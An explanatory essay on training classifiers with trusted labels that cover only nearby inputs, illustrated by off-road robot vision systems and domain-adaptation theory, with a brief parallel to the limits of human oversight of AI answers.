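# Proxy labels and out-of-distribution generalisation when reliable supervision covers only part of the input range

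## The problem: labels for near inputs, decisions about far ones

In supervised machine learning, a program learns to sort inputs into categories from examples labelled with the right answer. This works best when the examples resemble the inputs the program will be given later. Sometimes they cannot, because the instrument or person supplying the answers can label only some of the inputs. A robot's laser measures the ground close by while its camera sees much farther, and a person can mark an AI system's answers to easy questions but not to the hardest ones. The system must still act on the inputs that cannot be labelled. Out-of-distribution generalisation is how well a learned rule works on inputs that come from a different source than its training examples. A common substitute for the missing answers is the proxy label, which is based on something correlated with the property of interest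 (colour, say) rather than on a measurement of the property itself.

### Basic terms

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It uses features, which are recorded properties of the input, such as the colour or height of a patch of ground. A label is the category attached to an example as its answer. Google's introductory material on machine learning distinguishes training, when a program builds its model from labelled examples, from inference, when it applies the finished model to unlabelled ones. For example, a spam filter trains on emails that people have marked, then runs on new, unmarked emails.

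Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. In the example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model with 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80%. The error rate is the proportion of incorrect predictions, here 20%.

An error rate belongs to a rule and a source of inputs together, never to the rule alone. The training distribution is the source of the training inputs: it fixes which kinds of input turn up and how often. If D is a distribution, h(x) the answer that rule h gives for input x, and y(x) the correct label, then

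err(h, D) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y(x)], with x drawn from D.

Change D and the error rate may change, even though nobody has touched the rule.

### The set-up

Inputs come from two distributions, one covering the trusted (near) range and the other the far range. Near inputs have trusted labels, which someone obtained by measuring or checking the property of interest. Far inputs have no reliable labels at training time. A single classifier, h, has to handle both. Its designers can estimate its error on near inputs, err(h, near), but they often need to know its error on far inputs, err(h, far).

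Mobile robots are the clearest example because "near" and "far" are literal distances. The robot needs to estimate traversability, which *A Survey of Traversability Estimation for Mobile Robots* (Sevastopoulos and Konstantopoulos, 2022) describes as the difficulty of driving through a region, given the terrain and the robot's mechanical abilities. The software commonly divides the ground into a grid and assigns each cell a value. Early work classified ground as either passable or impassable.

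Many robots find those values with stereo vision, which calculates depth by comparing images from two cameras. In *Online Learning for Offroad Robots*, Hadsell, Sermanet and colleagues put the limit of reliable stereo at 10 or 12 metres for typical cameras. They compared the result to driving in fog, with the robot entering dead ends that a person looking at the same picture would have avoided. Their remedy, near-to-far learning, trains a classifier on nearby image patches with stereo labels and then runs it on patches farther away. The desert-racing car Stanley and the test robots of the American LAGR programme both learned this way.

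The same arrangement applies beyond stereo and driving. Nava, Guzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry*, described it in general terms: the short-range sensor responds directly to the thing of interest, while the long-range sensor collects a lot of information that is hard to interpret. They suggested, among other applications, a robot vacuum with a dust detector in its intake. The detector measures whether a patch of floor was dirty, and its reading becomes the label for the camera's earlier image of that patch.

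Better sensors have extended the range that a robot can perceive reliably, but that range is still limited. Fahnestock, Fuentes and colleagues, in *Far-Field Image-Based Traversability Mapping for A Priori Unknown Natural Environments*, noted that returns from laser scanners and depth cameras quickly grow sparse with distance. In their simulations, the robot could observe driving costs within 25 metres and had to predict them between 25 and 100 metres. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, still noted that onboard sensors perceive only the immediate surroundings, while good routes depend on terrain well beyond. They used satellite and aerial data to cover that terrain.

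A robot later reaches some of the far ground and can label it then. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) builds its training labels this way, accumulating the measurements that a vehicle makes later in the same drive. These labels are useful for the next drive, but they arrive too late for the decision already made, and they cover only ground near the route the vehicle chose.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot has trusted labels for 1,000 nearby cells. Of these, 600 are flat brown ground, which it can cross, and 400 are tall green bush, which it cannot. Another 1,000 cells farther away have no labels. Most are the same two kinds, but 150 are flat green grass, which the robot could cross, and 50 are upright brown rocks, which it could not.

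The two simple rules available are the colour rule, which classifies a cell as passable if it is brown, and the shape rule, which classifies a cell as passable if it is flat.

| Kind of cell | Near cells (labelled) | Far cells (unlabelled) | Truth | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat brown ground | 600 | 500 | passable | passable | passable |
| Tall green bush | 400 | 300 | impassable | impassable | impassable |
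| Flat green grass | 0 | 150 | passable | impassable | passable |
| Upright brown rock | 0 | 50 | impassable | passable | impassable |

Both rules score 100% on the near cells. On the far cells, the shape rule makes no errors, while the colour rule makes 200, an error rate of 20%.

That 20% combines two kinds of mistake with different consequences. The colour rule classifies 550 far cells as passable, but 50 of them (9.1%) are rocks. A planner that relies on these predictions may send the robot into a rock. The rule also classifies 450 far cells as impassable, but 150 of them (a third) are grass that the robot could have crossed. These mistakes cause detours, and they are harder to discover by driving because a robot that follows the colour rule avoids green ground and may never get close enough to find out that some of it is passable.

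No test that uses only the near cells, their labels and a rule's answers for them could have picked out the better rule, because the two rules give the same answer on all 1,000 cells. Setting aside 200 of the near cells for a final test doesn't help, since both rules get all of them right. Nor does collecting 10,000 more near cells, as long as they are all flat brown ground or tall green bush.

If a rule fixed in advance makes no errors on 1,000 cells drawn independently from the near distribution, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on that distribution is below about 0.3%. This is true of both rules, but the bound applies only to err(h, near). In the example, err(h, far) for the colour rule is 20%.

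*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives a theoretical result with the same structure. It constructs two possible target rules under which an expert's successful demonstrations are identical, although the rules give opposite verdicts on one case that arises in deployment. A learner that has only the demonstrations must behave the same way under both. If it answers "yes" on that case with probability p, it errs with probability p under one target and 1 − p under the other, so under at least one of them its error probability is at least one half. A single label from the region where the targets disagree would show which one is correct, just as one trusted label on a grass or rock cell is enough to reject the colour rule in the robot example.

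Designers of near-to-far systems have had to make an assumption about whether far ground contains such cells. In a 2010 article on software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Tech Briefs wrote that the approach is viable because the same classes of obstacle are typically present at middle distances and far away. In the worked example, that assumption holds for 800 of the 1,000 far cells, and all the colour rule's errors fall in the other 200. Real terrain is also more varied than the table. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that ground of a single category can differ in traversability, so even correctly identifying "grass" may not establish whether a vehicle can cross it.

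The accuracy figures published for two robot navigation systems estimate err(h, near), because both were scored against stereo labels. Procopio, Strohmann and colleagues (2007), in *Using Binary Classifiers to Augment Stereo Vision for Enhanced Autonomous Robot Navigation*, trained classifiers on colour values from stereo-labelled parts of an image. The best of five reached 95.21% accuracy over four sets of recorded drives, scored on other pixels that stereo could also label. They left out the pixels that stereo could not label, since these had no answer to score against. Hadsell and colleagues likewise measured their 15.14% error rate against stereo labels. Both groups also drove real robots with their systems, which provides a different, less exact kind of evidence that the far predictions were of some use.

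### Three problems that look similar

Labels can be scarce in other ways, and the remedies do not automatically carry over from one kind of scarcity to another. The differences are easy to compute in the example, where the two rules disagree on 200 of the 2,000 near and far cells, or one in ten.

The most familiar shortage is *sparse labels*, where the labels are few but come from the whole range. Suppose someone picks 20 of the 2,000 cells at random and labels them correctly. The chance that all 20 miss the cells on which the rules disagree is about 0.9 to the power 20, or 12%. With 50 labels it falls to roughly 0.5%. So 50 random labels will almost certainly expose the colour rule, while 1,000 labels from the near range never will. Labels are usually sparse because they are expensive. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) treats the oversight of AI systems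 as a problem of this type, in which cost limits accurate feedback, and finds conditions under which a mixture of a few good labels and many poor ones beats either alone. A larger budget helps when labels are sparse, but not when no one can supply the far labels.

With *noisy labels*, every part of the range has labels, but some are wrong. Suppose each of the 2,000 labels has a 10% chance of being flipped, regardless of what the cell looks like. The shape rule would then agree with about 90% of the labels. The colour rule would agree with about 90% on the 1,800 undisputed cells but only 10% on the other 200, or 82% overall. The noise makes the rules harder to tell apart, but an eight-point gap remains, and more labels make it clearer. With perfect labels for near inputs only, there is no gap. (Noise that depended on colour would differ from random flips because it would systematically favour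 the colour rule.) In practice, robots often have both noisy labels and a limited labelled range. Hadsell and colleagues, for example, listed glare and tall grass among the causes of poor stereo labels inside the trusted range.

The third case is *labels missing at random*, which statisticians call "missing completely at random". Suppose a coin toss decides whether to delete each of the 2,000 labels. About 1,000 remain, as many as the robot had in the original example, but around 100 of them are now for grass or rocks, and the colour rule gets all of those wrong. In the near-to-far problem, whether a label is missing depends on distance, and the missing labels are exactly the ones that would have distinguished the rules. A data file with half its labels blank looks much the same in both cases, so an engineer has to find out why labels are missing before trusting a score computed on the rest.

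### The parallel with AI oversight

The supervision of AI systems can take the same form. People can check a system's answers to some questions and not to others, and developers want one system that answers both kinds well. The essay *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* notes that developers can train a model to answer questions using only questions that humans can answer. Checkable questions correspond to the near cells and uncheckable ones to the far cells, and two systems could give identical answers to every checkable question while differing on the rest. Researchers call performance on hard tasks after training on easy ones easy-to-hard generalisation. The comparison with vision is not new to this field. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses object recognition to illustrate how a system's ethical judgements might extend to new situations, and describes the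 analogy as loose.

The analogy with distance may fail because difficulty has no agreed unit and varies with the judge. A robot's distance estimates can be poor, but a tape measure can show how far off they are. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) concerns tasks that are beyond any single person, but on which each specialist can still say whether an answer from their own field is compatible with the question. A case that one specialist can't judge may be routine for another, so no single line separates the questions that can be checked from those that can't. An overseer can also mistake a question they can't check for one they can, and will then supply a wrong label believing it can be trusted.

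## How robots learn to see far from short-range sensors

A near-to-far classifier trains on images of ground paired with trusted labels. The labels always come from close range, but the images can be taken from farther away. Stanley collected both at the same moment, so it trained only on near views. The LAGR robots also stored earlier views of a place and labelled them once stereo could measure it. Later systems use measurements the vehicle makes as it drives on to label images it took from much farther back. This adds real far views to the training set. Without them, designers have to assume that far ground looks like near ground of the same kind.

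### Stanley: label and image from the same frame

Stanley was a driverless car from Stanford University that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a 132-mile desert race organised by the US military's research agency. Its lasers could find flat ground only to about 22 metres. Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues (2006), in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, described how a camera extended that range. They did not give the car a fixed idea of what a road looks like. The software built one from the ground in front of it and kept rebuilding it as the car drove:

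1. The lasers find a patch of flat ground just ahead.
2. The software locates that patch in the camera image and collects the colours of its pixels.
3. It fits a Gaussian model to those colours, which records their average and how much they vary around it.
4. It compares the other pixels in the image with the model and counts those within three standard deviations as road.
5. It projects the result onto a map of the ground, which reaches about 70 metres.

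The measure in step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how many standard deviations separate a colour from the average. For a pixel with colour x, an average road colour μ and a covariance matrix Σ (the table of how the colour channels vary, alone and together), it is

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

If red, green and blue vary independently, this reduces to dividing each channel's difference by its standard deviation, squaring the three results, adding them and taking the square root.

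Suppose the road has an average colour of (150, 130, 100), with a standard deviation of 5 in each channel. A green shrub at (110, 140, 80) differs from the road by −40, 10 and −20, or −8, 2 and −4 standard deviations. Its distance is √(64 + 4 + 16) = 9.2, so the software rejects it. A brown rock at (155, 133, 98) differs by only 1, 0.6 and −0.4 standard deviations. Its distance is 1.2, so the software mistakes it for road.

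A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. If road colours follow the Gaussian exactly, a threshold of 3 accepts about 97% of road pixels. The threshold would have to drop to about 1.2 to reject the rock, and would then also reject roughly two thirds of the road. The model uses only colour, and the rock and the road overlap in colour. Dahlkamp and colleagues acknowledged that their system could not detect a brown object on a brown road.

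Stanley's team scored the vision map on cells 25 to 50 metres ahead, which the lasers could not yet measure, by comparing its predictions with the laser map of the same ground once the car had got there. This tests far predictions directly, unlike a score on pixels that already have labels, but it covers only ground that the car went on to approach. In testing, Stanley avoided 180 of 181 obstacles. That result is for the whole car, including the lasers, so it doesn't show how many obstacles the colour model would have caught alone.

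The team used the colour model only to adjust Stanley's speed limit, which rose from 25 to 35 mph when the camera showed clear road farther ahead. Stanley planned its path from the laser map alone. This limited the damage from either kind of error. If the model mistook road for an obstacle, the car stayed at 25 mph and lost a little time. If it mistook a brown rock for road, the car approached at 35 mph until the lasers detected the rock. The second error was still risky, because stopping from 35 mph within 22 metres takes a deceleration of about 5.6 m/s², twice what it takes from 25 mph, even with no delay before braking. But the car might have been able to steer around the rock, since its path did not depend on the camera.

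Stanley finished the race in about 6 hours 54 minutes. When the team replayed the race logs with the speed capped at 25 mph, it took about 7 hours 5 minutes, so vision saved under 3% of the race time. The slower time would have put Stanley just behind the runner-up, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm.

### The LAGR robots: the same place seen again

LAGR (Learning Applied to Ground Robots) was a later DARPA programme that gave every team the same small wheeled robot, with two pairs of stereo cameras, a GPS receiver and a bumper. The robot had to reach a given GPS position across ground it had never seen. Several teams, including Max Bajracharya and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used near-to-far learning. Hadsell and colleagues, with Yann LeCun's group at New York University, built a system that could train on some far views as well as near ones.

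The robot's trusted labels came from stereo vision, which was reliable to about 12 metres. The software fitted a plane to the ground in the stereo data, then labelled points on the plane as ground and points above it as obstacles.

One difficulty in applying these labels farther out was size. A bush 35 metres away is a seventh as tall in the image as the same bush at 5 metres. A classifier that looks only at small patches of colour or texture can ignore this, but one that uses shape cannot. Hadsell and colleagues wanted to use shape, because the most informative part of an obstacle is often its foot, where it meets the ground. They therefore built a *distance-normalised image pyramid*. The software drew 36 imaginary lines across the ground, each about 12% farther away than the last, cut out a strip of the image around each line and resized every strip to a height of 12 pixels. In the resized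 strips, the near bush and the far bush have about the same height, which makes far inputs more like the near ones used in training. (Resizing can't restore detail, of course: the far bush started with fewer pixels.)

The pyramid makes near and far views comparable. Hadsell and colleagues also trained on far views directly, using a method they called label propagation. Suppose the robot photographs a bush 25 metres ahead. Stereo can't label it at that distance, so the software stores the view with the bush's estimated position. When the robot is 10 metres from the bush, stereo marks it as an obstacle. The software then looks up all stored views of that position, finds the one from 25 metres and adds it to the training data, labelled as an obstacle.

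The lookup depends on position, which the software estimates beyond stereo range by assuming that the ground continues in the plane it fitted nearby. This estimate can be wrong on a slope or behind a rise, and the software may then attach a label to a view of something else. *Learning Long-Range Vision for an Offroad Robot* (Hadsell, 2008) lists a changing ground plane as a source of range error. The projection also places objects that stick up above the ground too far away.

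A memory buffer kept the training data balanced. A robot crossing an open lawn might see thousands of patches of grass and hardly any obstacles, and a classifier trained on only the latest images could stop recognising obstacles. The software kept separate stores of passable and impassable examples and trained the classifier on both at every frame. The version described in the thesis had five stores, one per terrain category, each holding up to 1,000 examples. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It started from average weights learned on earlier drives, adjusted them at each frame and then classified the whole image.

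Training during the drive more than halved the error against stereo labels, from 32.06% with the average weights alone to 15.14% with the full system. Hadsell and colleagues reported that the 2007 system could detect obstacles and paths at 30 to 40 metres. In *Learning long‐range vision for autonomous off‐road driving*, Hadsell, Ben and colleagues (2009) reported a range of more than 100 metres with features learned by a deep network.

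The closest thing to a measurement of the classifier's accuracy beyond stereo range is a test in the thesis. A person marked the obstacles by hand in 160 images from 25 recorded drives, so the test no longer depended on stereo. The best version misclassified 7.86% of the labelled area, compared with 12.64% for a version whose weights stayed fixed during the drive and 19.37% for one using simple features of the kind used in 2007. On most of the images, the classifier was also more accurate than the stereo labels it had learned from, which Hadsell attributed to the classifier smoothing out noise in those labels.

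The 7.86% error rate is an average over image area, and most of the ground area in an image is near ground, because a pixel at the bottom covers a few centimetres while one near the horizon covers a very long stretch. A classifier could therefore do badly past 50 metres and still score well. Hadsell also pointed out that the person drawing the labels had only the image to go by. If something looks passable in the image but isn't, this test may well count the classifier's mistake as correct.

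The field tests avoid that objection because the robot had to drive on the actual ground. On the first three courses, Hadsell compared the full system with the same robot running without long-range vision. On the fourth, Hadsell compared it with Carnegie Mellon's baseline software, which used stereo vision out to 10 metres and did no learning. An intervention means a person had to rescue the robot.

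| Course | Time, short-range | Time, long-range | Distance, short-range | Distance, long-range | Interventions, short-range | Interventions, long-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow wooded path | 321 s | 155.5 s | 271.9 m | 166.8 m | 3 | 0 |
| Wide road beside a dead end | 196.1 s | 142.2 s | 207.5 m | 165.1 m | 1 | 0 |
| Linked clearings | 123.7 s | 108.7 s | 122.9 m | 113.8 m | 0 | 0 |
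| Barrier of tall grass | 503.8 s | 254.2 s | 479.2 m | 314.0 m | 1 | 0 |

Over the four courses, long-range vision cut the total time by 42% and the distance by 30%. On the second course, the short-range robot turned into a dead end and got stuck in scrub, while the long-range robot drove straight down the road. On the fourth, the short-range robot drove up to the grass and found its way along the edge, while the long-range robot planned a route around the grass from far away.

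I put less weight on the size of these gains than on their direction. With long-range vision switched off, the robot could detect obstacles only within 5 metres, less than half the 12 metres that stereo could label. Some of the improvement on the first three courses may therefore come from detecting obstacles between 5 and 12 metres away, where trusted labels existed. The fourth course was the only one where the baseline could see 10 metres, and the long-range system clearly beat it there.

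Unlike Stanley, these robots used far predictions to choose the route. This was acceptable because they drove at about 1 metre per second, and a separate stereo process, updating 8 to 10 times per second, steered them around anything within 5 metres. A bad far prediction therefore usually meant an unnecessary detour. Hadsell's software also delayed the decision about each map cell by adding up predictions from successive images, giving less weight to distant ones and treating a cell with little evidence as unknown. This helps when errors vary from one image to the next, but much less when the classifier makes the same mistake every time. According to the thesis, for example, the system may mislabel distant ground that looks very different from anything nearby, and correct the error only after the robot has come closer or met something similar.

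### Labels gathered on arrival

Label propagation used a later measurement to label an earlier image. Later researchers made this their main source of training data and no longer required the trusted sensor to measure the ground from a distance.

Nava and colleagues tested the idea at table-top scale. Their robot had a camera and infrared sensors that could detect an obstacle within 5 to 10 centimetres. If the robot took a picture and then drove forward 10 centimetres, the infrared reading at the new position became the label for "obstacle 10 centimetres ahead" in the earlier picture. They did this for every centimetre from 0 to 30. If the robot had never reached a position, they left that label unknown and excluded it from training.

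To collect labels at many distances, the robot responded to each obstacle by turning to each of five directions in turn, backing up 30 centimetres and driving forward again. It collected 50,000 training examples in about 90 minutes across ten settings. Nava and colleagues then tested the network in new settings using AUC, the chance that it rates a random case with an obstacle above a random case without one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was highest at around 4 to 8 centimetres, declined with distance and fell to 0.5 past 28 centimetres. More labels would not have helped beyond that distance, because the camera pointed slightly downward and the obstacles did not appear in the image.

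In a simulation in the same paper, a larger robot had to predict whether the floor at various points around it was bright or dark. It succeeded even for some points behind it that none of its cameras could see. The floor pattern changed gradually, so the colour of the visible floor was a good guide to the colour of the hidden floor nearby. That inference is legitimate as long as the pattern holds, but it would have no basis on a floor with abrupt edges, and a good average score on smooth floors would not reveal the problem.

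### Learning during a fast drive

*Learning-on-the-Drive* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2023) applied labelling on arrival to an all-terrain vehicle. The vehicle's LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance in many directions, gave good measurements to about 30 metres. After the camera takes an image, the system, called ALTER, collects LiDAR data for another 5 seconds, then projects the resulting map back onto the image. At 10 metres per second the vehicle covers 50 metres in that time, so ALTER can label ground about 80 metres from where the camera took the image. It keeps only ground within 30 metres of the vehicle's path and within 100 metres of the camera's position, and removes anything hidden in the original image.

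The vehicle trains its model while it drives. Chen and colleagues gave it 45 seconds to gather labels and train in a new environment, then tested it on the next 30 seconds. They used forest in Pennsylvania and dry hills in California, starting in each place with a model trained in the other. For the test, they labelled the ground in images by hand as low-cost, medium-cost or high-cost. They scored the predictions by mean intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the hand labels assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over the classes.

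| Method | Pixels beyond 10 m | Whole upper half of image |
|---|---|---|
| ALTER after 45 seconds | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| ALTER without adaptation | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| LiDAR alone | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Labels that ALTER trained on | 0.57 | 0.62 |

ALTER beat LiDAR alone, and it beat its own training labels, as the LAGR classifier had. Most of the benefit of adaptation came from the hills. On one hill drive, the model trained in green forest scored 0.33 without adaptation and 0.71 with it; on one forest drive, the figures were 0.69 and 0.75. It's hard to say how much of this holds at 80 or 100 metres, because the first column starts at 10 metres and includes only pixels that LiDAR could label, and the second mixes near and far. The test drives also continued straight on from the training drives, so the ground was much like what the model had just learned from.

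ALTER gives the highest cost, 10, to anything at least 1 metre tall. It scores anything shorter between 0 and 6 by how flat and how steep the surface is, and treats only scores of 7.5 or more as impassable. So a boulder 90 centimetres tall gets a medium-cost label even when the robot is close to it, because getting closer makes the LiDAR's height measurement more accurate but doesn't change the rule that turns height into a label.

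Like Stanley, ALTER can fall back on its trusted sensor. It compares recent images with those its models trained on, and switches to LiDAR if the images look too unfamiliar or its recent predictions have been poor. When Chen and colleagues simulated a camera failure on a forest drive, the system scored 0.59, compared with 0.34 without this mechanism and 0.50 for LiDAR alone. Falling back means losing the long-range view, since LiDAR provides little information past its own range.

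### RoadRunner: using an entire minute of driving

Frey, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *RoadRunner*, started with their existing driving software, X-Racer, which judged terrain from LiDAR and cameras using hand-written rules. X-Racer worked best close to the vehicle. For instance, the vehicle might need to get near a tree before X-Racer could establish that the ground under the branches was passable. The researchers ran X-Racer on recorded drives, combined its maps over a 60-second window and trained a network to predict the combined map from the sensor data available at a single moment. They call this learning in hindsight.

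Frey and colleagues combined the maps by keeping X-Racer's latest rating of each piece of ground, provided that its confidence was high enough. They had tried the more cautious rule of keeping the worst rating, but it marked too much ground as dangerous, because X-Racer often rated uncertain ground as impassable from a distance and corrected the rating later.

RoadRunner's map covered a 100-metre square centred on the vehicle, so it reached 50 metres straight ahead. Compared with X-Racer running live, RoadRunner reduced the mean squared error of the traversability estimates by 52.3% and the average error of the height estimates by 36.0%. It also cut the delay between sensing and prediction from 500 to 140 milliseconds. At 15 metres per second, a vehicle travels more than 5 metres in the time saved. The follow-up, *RoadRunner M&M*, extended the predictions to 100 metres.

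These figures measure how closely the network matches the combined maps. The developers call these maps "pseudo ground truth" and warn that they only approximate the real terrain. A network that matches them well has learned to predict what X-Racer would output from closer up. If X-Racer's output is wrong for some kind of ground even at close range, the network learns the same error, and a comparison with the same maps will not reveal it.

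### FITAM and what remains unlabelled

The newest systems give up precision to gain distance. Fahnestock and colleagues' FITAM predicts driving costs out to 100 metres and needs only a camera once trained. The LAGR software placed distant pixels on its map by assuming flat ground, but small errors in that assumption become large ones far away. Estimating depth from a single image isn't precise enough either. Fahnestock and colleagues cite errors of about 13 metres at a distance of 80 metres. FITAM avoids the problem by dividing the area in front of the robot into large wedge-shaped bins and predicting one cost for each. In the simulated version, each direction had three bins, 25 metres deep.

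The training labels come from maps that the robot built as it drove. For each bin, the software considers the classes of terrain that cover at least 20% of the cells and picks the one that is easiest to cross. If no class reaches 20%, it discards the example. The outermost bins have an area of about 430 square metres, so 86 square metres of road can be enough to label a whole bin "fast", even if the rest is forest. This makes sense for choosing a direction, since a robot needs only one way through, but it doesn't help the robot avoid a particular rock.

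FITAM also averages the outputs of 15 small models and uses the differences between them to estimate uncertainty. It adds a prediction to the map only when the uncertainty is low enough, and only in cells the robot has not observed, so predictions never replace direct measurements.

Fahnestock and colleagues report that FITAM navigated better in simulation than an earlier near-to-far method of the LAGR type, whose range they extended from 40 to 100 metres for the comparison. They also ran FITAM on a real robot in a forest with roads, using predictions at up to 100 metres. The simulated comparison put the older method at a slight disadvantage because they turned off its learning during the drive. That learning had more than halved the error in Hadsell and colleagues' tests. Even so, the results show that a camera can help a robot choose which way to go at eight times the range of LAGR-era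 stereo.

Labels gathered on arrival cover only ground near the vehicle's route, so ALTER has none for a field 60 metres to the side of its path. FITAM gives less weight to bins that the robot has only partly observed. Overhead images, which Viswanath and colleagues used in 2026, can fill some of the gaps. However, Fahnestock and colleagues note that trees can hide the ground from above and that a disaster can make the images out of date.

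Drivers and route planners choose ground that they expect to be good, so the ground missing from the labels is not a random sample. To reduce this bias, Fahnestock and colleagues sent their simulated robot to random destinations for ten hours with the far predictions switched off. Nava and colleagues had their robot approach obstacles on purpose. This is acceptable for a robot small enough for a person to pick up, but a full-sized vehicle can't safely collect labels for ditches by driving into them at 15 metres per second.

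Even when a robot reaches a place, the label it collects there may not measure the property of interest. To build its maps, FITAM uses a network to classify the terrain in each image, for example as road or grass, and then uses a table to assign each type a reasonable driving speed. The LiDAR locates the grass but doesn't measure whether the robot can cross that particular patch.

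## Why near-range labels do not determine far-range answers

In the robot example, the colour rule and the shape rule fit every near label and disagreed on a fifth of the far cells. The example was built to make that happen, but the argument behind it is general. It has three premises:

1. Trusted labels constrain a rule only on the *support* of the near data, meaning the set of inputs that the near distribution can produce.
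2. Many rules give the same answers on that support and different answers beyond it.
3. Training picks one of these rules because of preferences built into the training method. Evidence about the far range plays no part, since there is none.

If the premises hold, a classifier may still be right about far inputs, but the near labels alone can't be the reason.

### How many rules fit, and how training picks one

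The robot example has four kinds of cell, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label each kind passable or impassable. The near labels settle the answer for flat brown ground and tall green bush. That leaves four rules, all with a perfect near score:

| A cell is passable if it is... | Green grass | Brown rock | Far errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat | passable | impassable | 0 |
| flat or brown | passable | passable | 50 (5%) |
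| flat and brown | impassable | impassable | 150 (15%) |
| brown | impassable | passable | 200 (20%) |

The number of rules that fit the near-range labels grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of cell, and if 100 of those kinds appear in the near range, 2⁹²⁴ rules fit the labels perfectly.

A training method never considers most of these, because its design favours some over others. A small linear model shows how. Let colour be +1 for brown and −1 for green, let flatness be +1 for flat and −1 for upright, and let the model compute

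score = a × colour + b × flatness,

where a positive score means passable. The target is +1 for passable cells and −1 for the rest. On near cells colour and flatness always match, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The usual training procedure is gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. If it starts from zero, it ends at the perfect fit with the smallest a² + b², here a = b = ½. Grass and rock then both score exactly 0, a tie.

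Suppose an engineer records colour as +2 and −2 instead. The smallest perfect fit becomes a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. Grass then scores −0.6 and rock scores +0.6, so the model follows the colour rule. Doubling the flatness numbers instead would have produced the shape rule. The near labels and near accuracy are the same in all three cases, so the choice of units determines whether the robot drives into rocks.

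### Importance weighting

The standard statistical correction for training data with the wrong mix of inputs assumes *covariate shift*. This means that inputs occur with different frequencies in the near and far ranges, but any given input has the same correct label in both, so P_near(y | x) = P_far(y | x). The robot example satisfies this assumption because flat brown ground is passable at any distance.

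Shimodaira, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), analysed the correction now called importance weighting. Each near example counts in proportion to how much more common that input is in the far range:

w(x) = p_far(x) / p_near(x).

If each near input x has weight w(x) = p_far(x) / p_near(x), an input that is twice as common far away as nearby counts double. The weighted average loss over near inputs then equals the average loss over far inputs, because p_near(x) × w(x) = p_far(x). This works only if every input that can occur far away can also occur nearby.

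In the robot example, flat brown ground has a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and bush has a weight of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The weights for flat green grass (0.15/0) and rock (0.05/0) are undefined. An engineer who left those two out would calculate a weighted error of zero for the colour rule, because the rule makes no near errors. The engineer could notice the problem by averaging the weights over the near cells. The average should be 1, but here it is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the share of far ground that the near data doesn't cover.

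A little overlap between near and far cells is enough to define the weights, but not to make them useful. If one near cell in 1,000 were a brown rock, the weight for rock would be 0.05/0.001 = 50. In a sample of 1,000 near cells, each rock would add 50/1,000, or 5 percentage points, to the colour rule's estimated far error. The correct contribution from rocks is 5 points, so the estimate is right only if the sample contains exactly one rock, which has a 37% chance. There is also a 37% chance that it contains none, giving 0, and a 26% chance that it contains two or more, giving at least 10 points. The estimate is still correct on average, but it would take about 53,000 near labels to estimate the contribution from rocks as precisely as 1,000 randomly chosen far labels would. One stereo error on a rock would also distort the estimate as much as 50 errors on cells of weight 1.

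Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, made the same point about sample size and added that weighting can make results worse. They described two tasks in which inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner chooses a cutoff, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. Near inputs are spread over the whole interval, while far inputs all lie in a short stretch at the top, say from 0.95 to 1. The near labels are 1 up to 0.85, 0 from 0.85 to 0.95, and 1 above 0.95.

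Without weighting, the best cutoff is 0.85, which gets 5% of near inputs wrong. Weighting moves the cutoff to 1 because it removes the influence of everything below 0.95, where no far inputs occur. This cuts the far error from 100% to 0% if the far labels are all 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are all 0. The learner receives the same near labels and the same unlabelled far inputs in both tasks. The task with far labels of 0 violates covariate shift here, but the violation disappears if near and far points alternate along the top stretch so that no input belongs to both.

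### A bound on far error

A separate paper from the same year gives the best-known guarantee for learning across two distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every rule h in the set H from which the learner chooses,

err(h, far) ≤ err(h, near) + ½ d_HΔH(near, far) + λ.

With finite samples there is a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

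The middle term uses the *HΔH divergence*. Any two rules in H disagree at some rate on near inputs and at some rate on far inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of rules in H. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of err(h, near) + err(h, far) that any single rule h in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the lowest combined error. The far error of h is at most the far disagreement between h and h* plus the far error of h*. That far disagreement exceeds their near disagreement by at most half the divergence. Their near disagreement is at most the near error of h plus the near error of h*. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

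Suppose H contains only the colour and shape rules. They disagree on no near cells and 20% of far cells, so half the divergence is 0.2. The shape rule makes no errors anywhere, so λ is 0. The bound on far error is therefore 0 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for both rules, although the colour rule's actual far error is 0.2 and the shape rule's is 0. Every term in the bound would be the same if the true labels followed colour instead.

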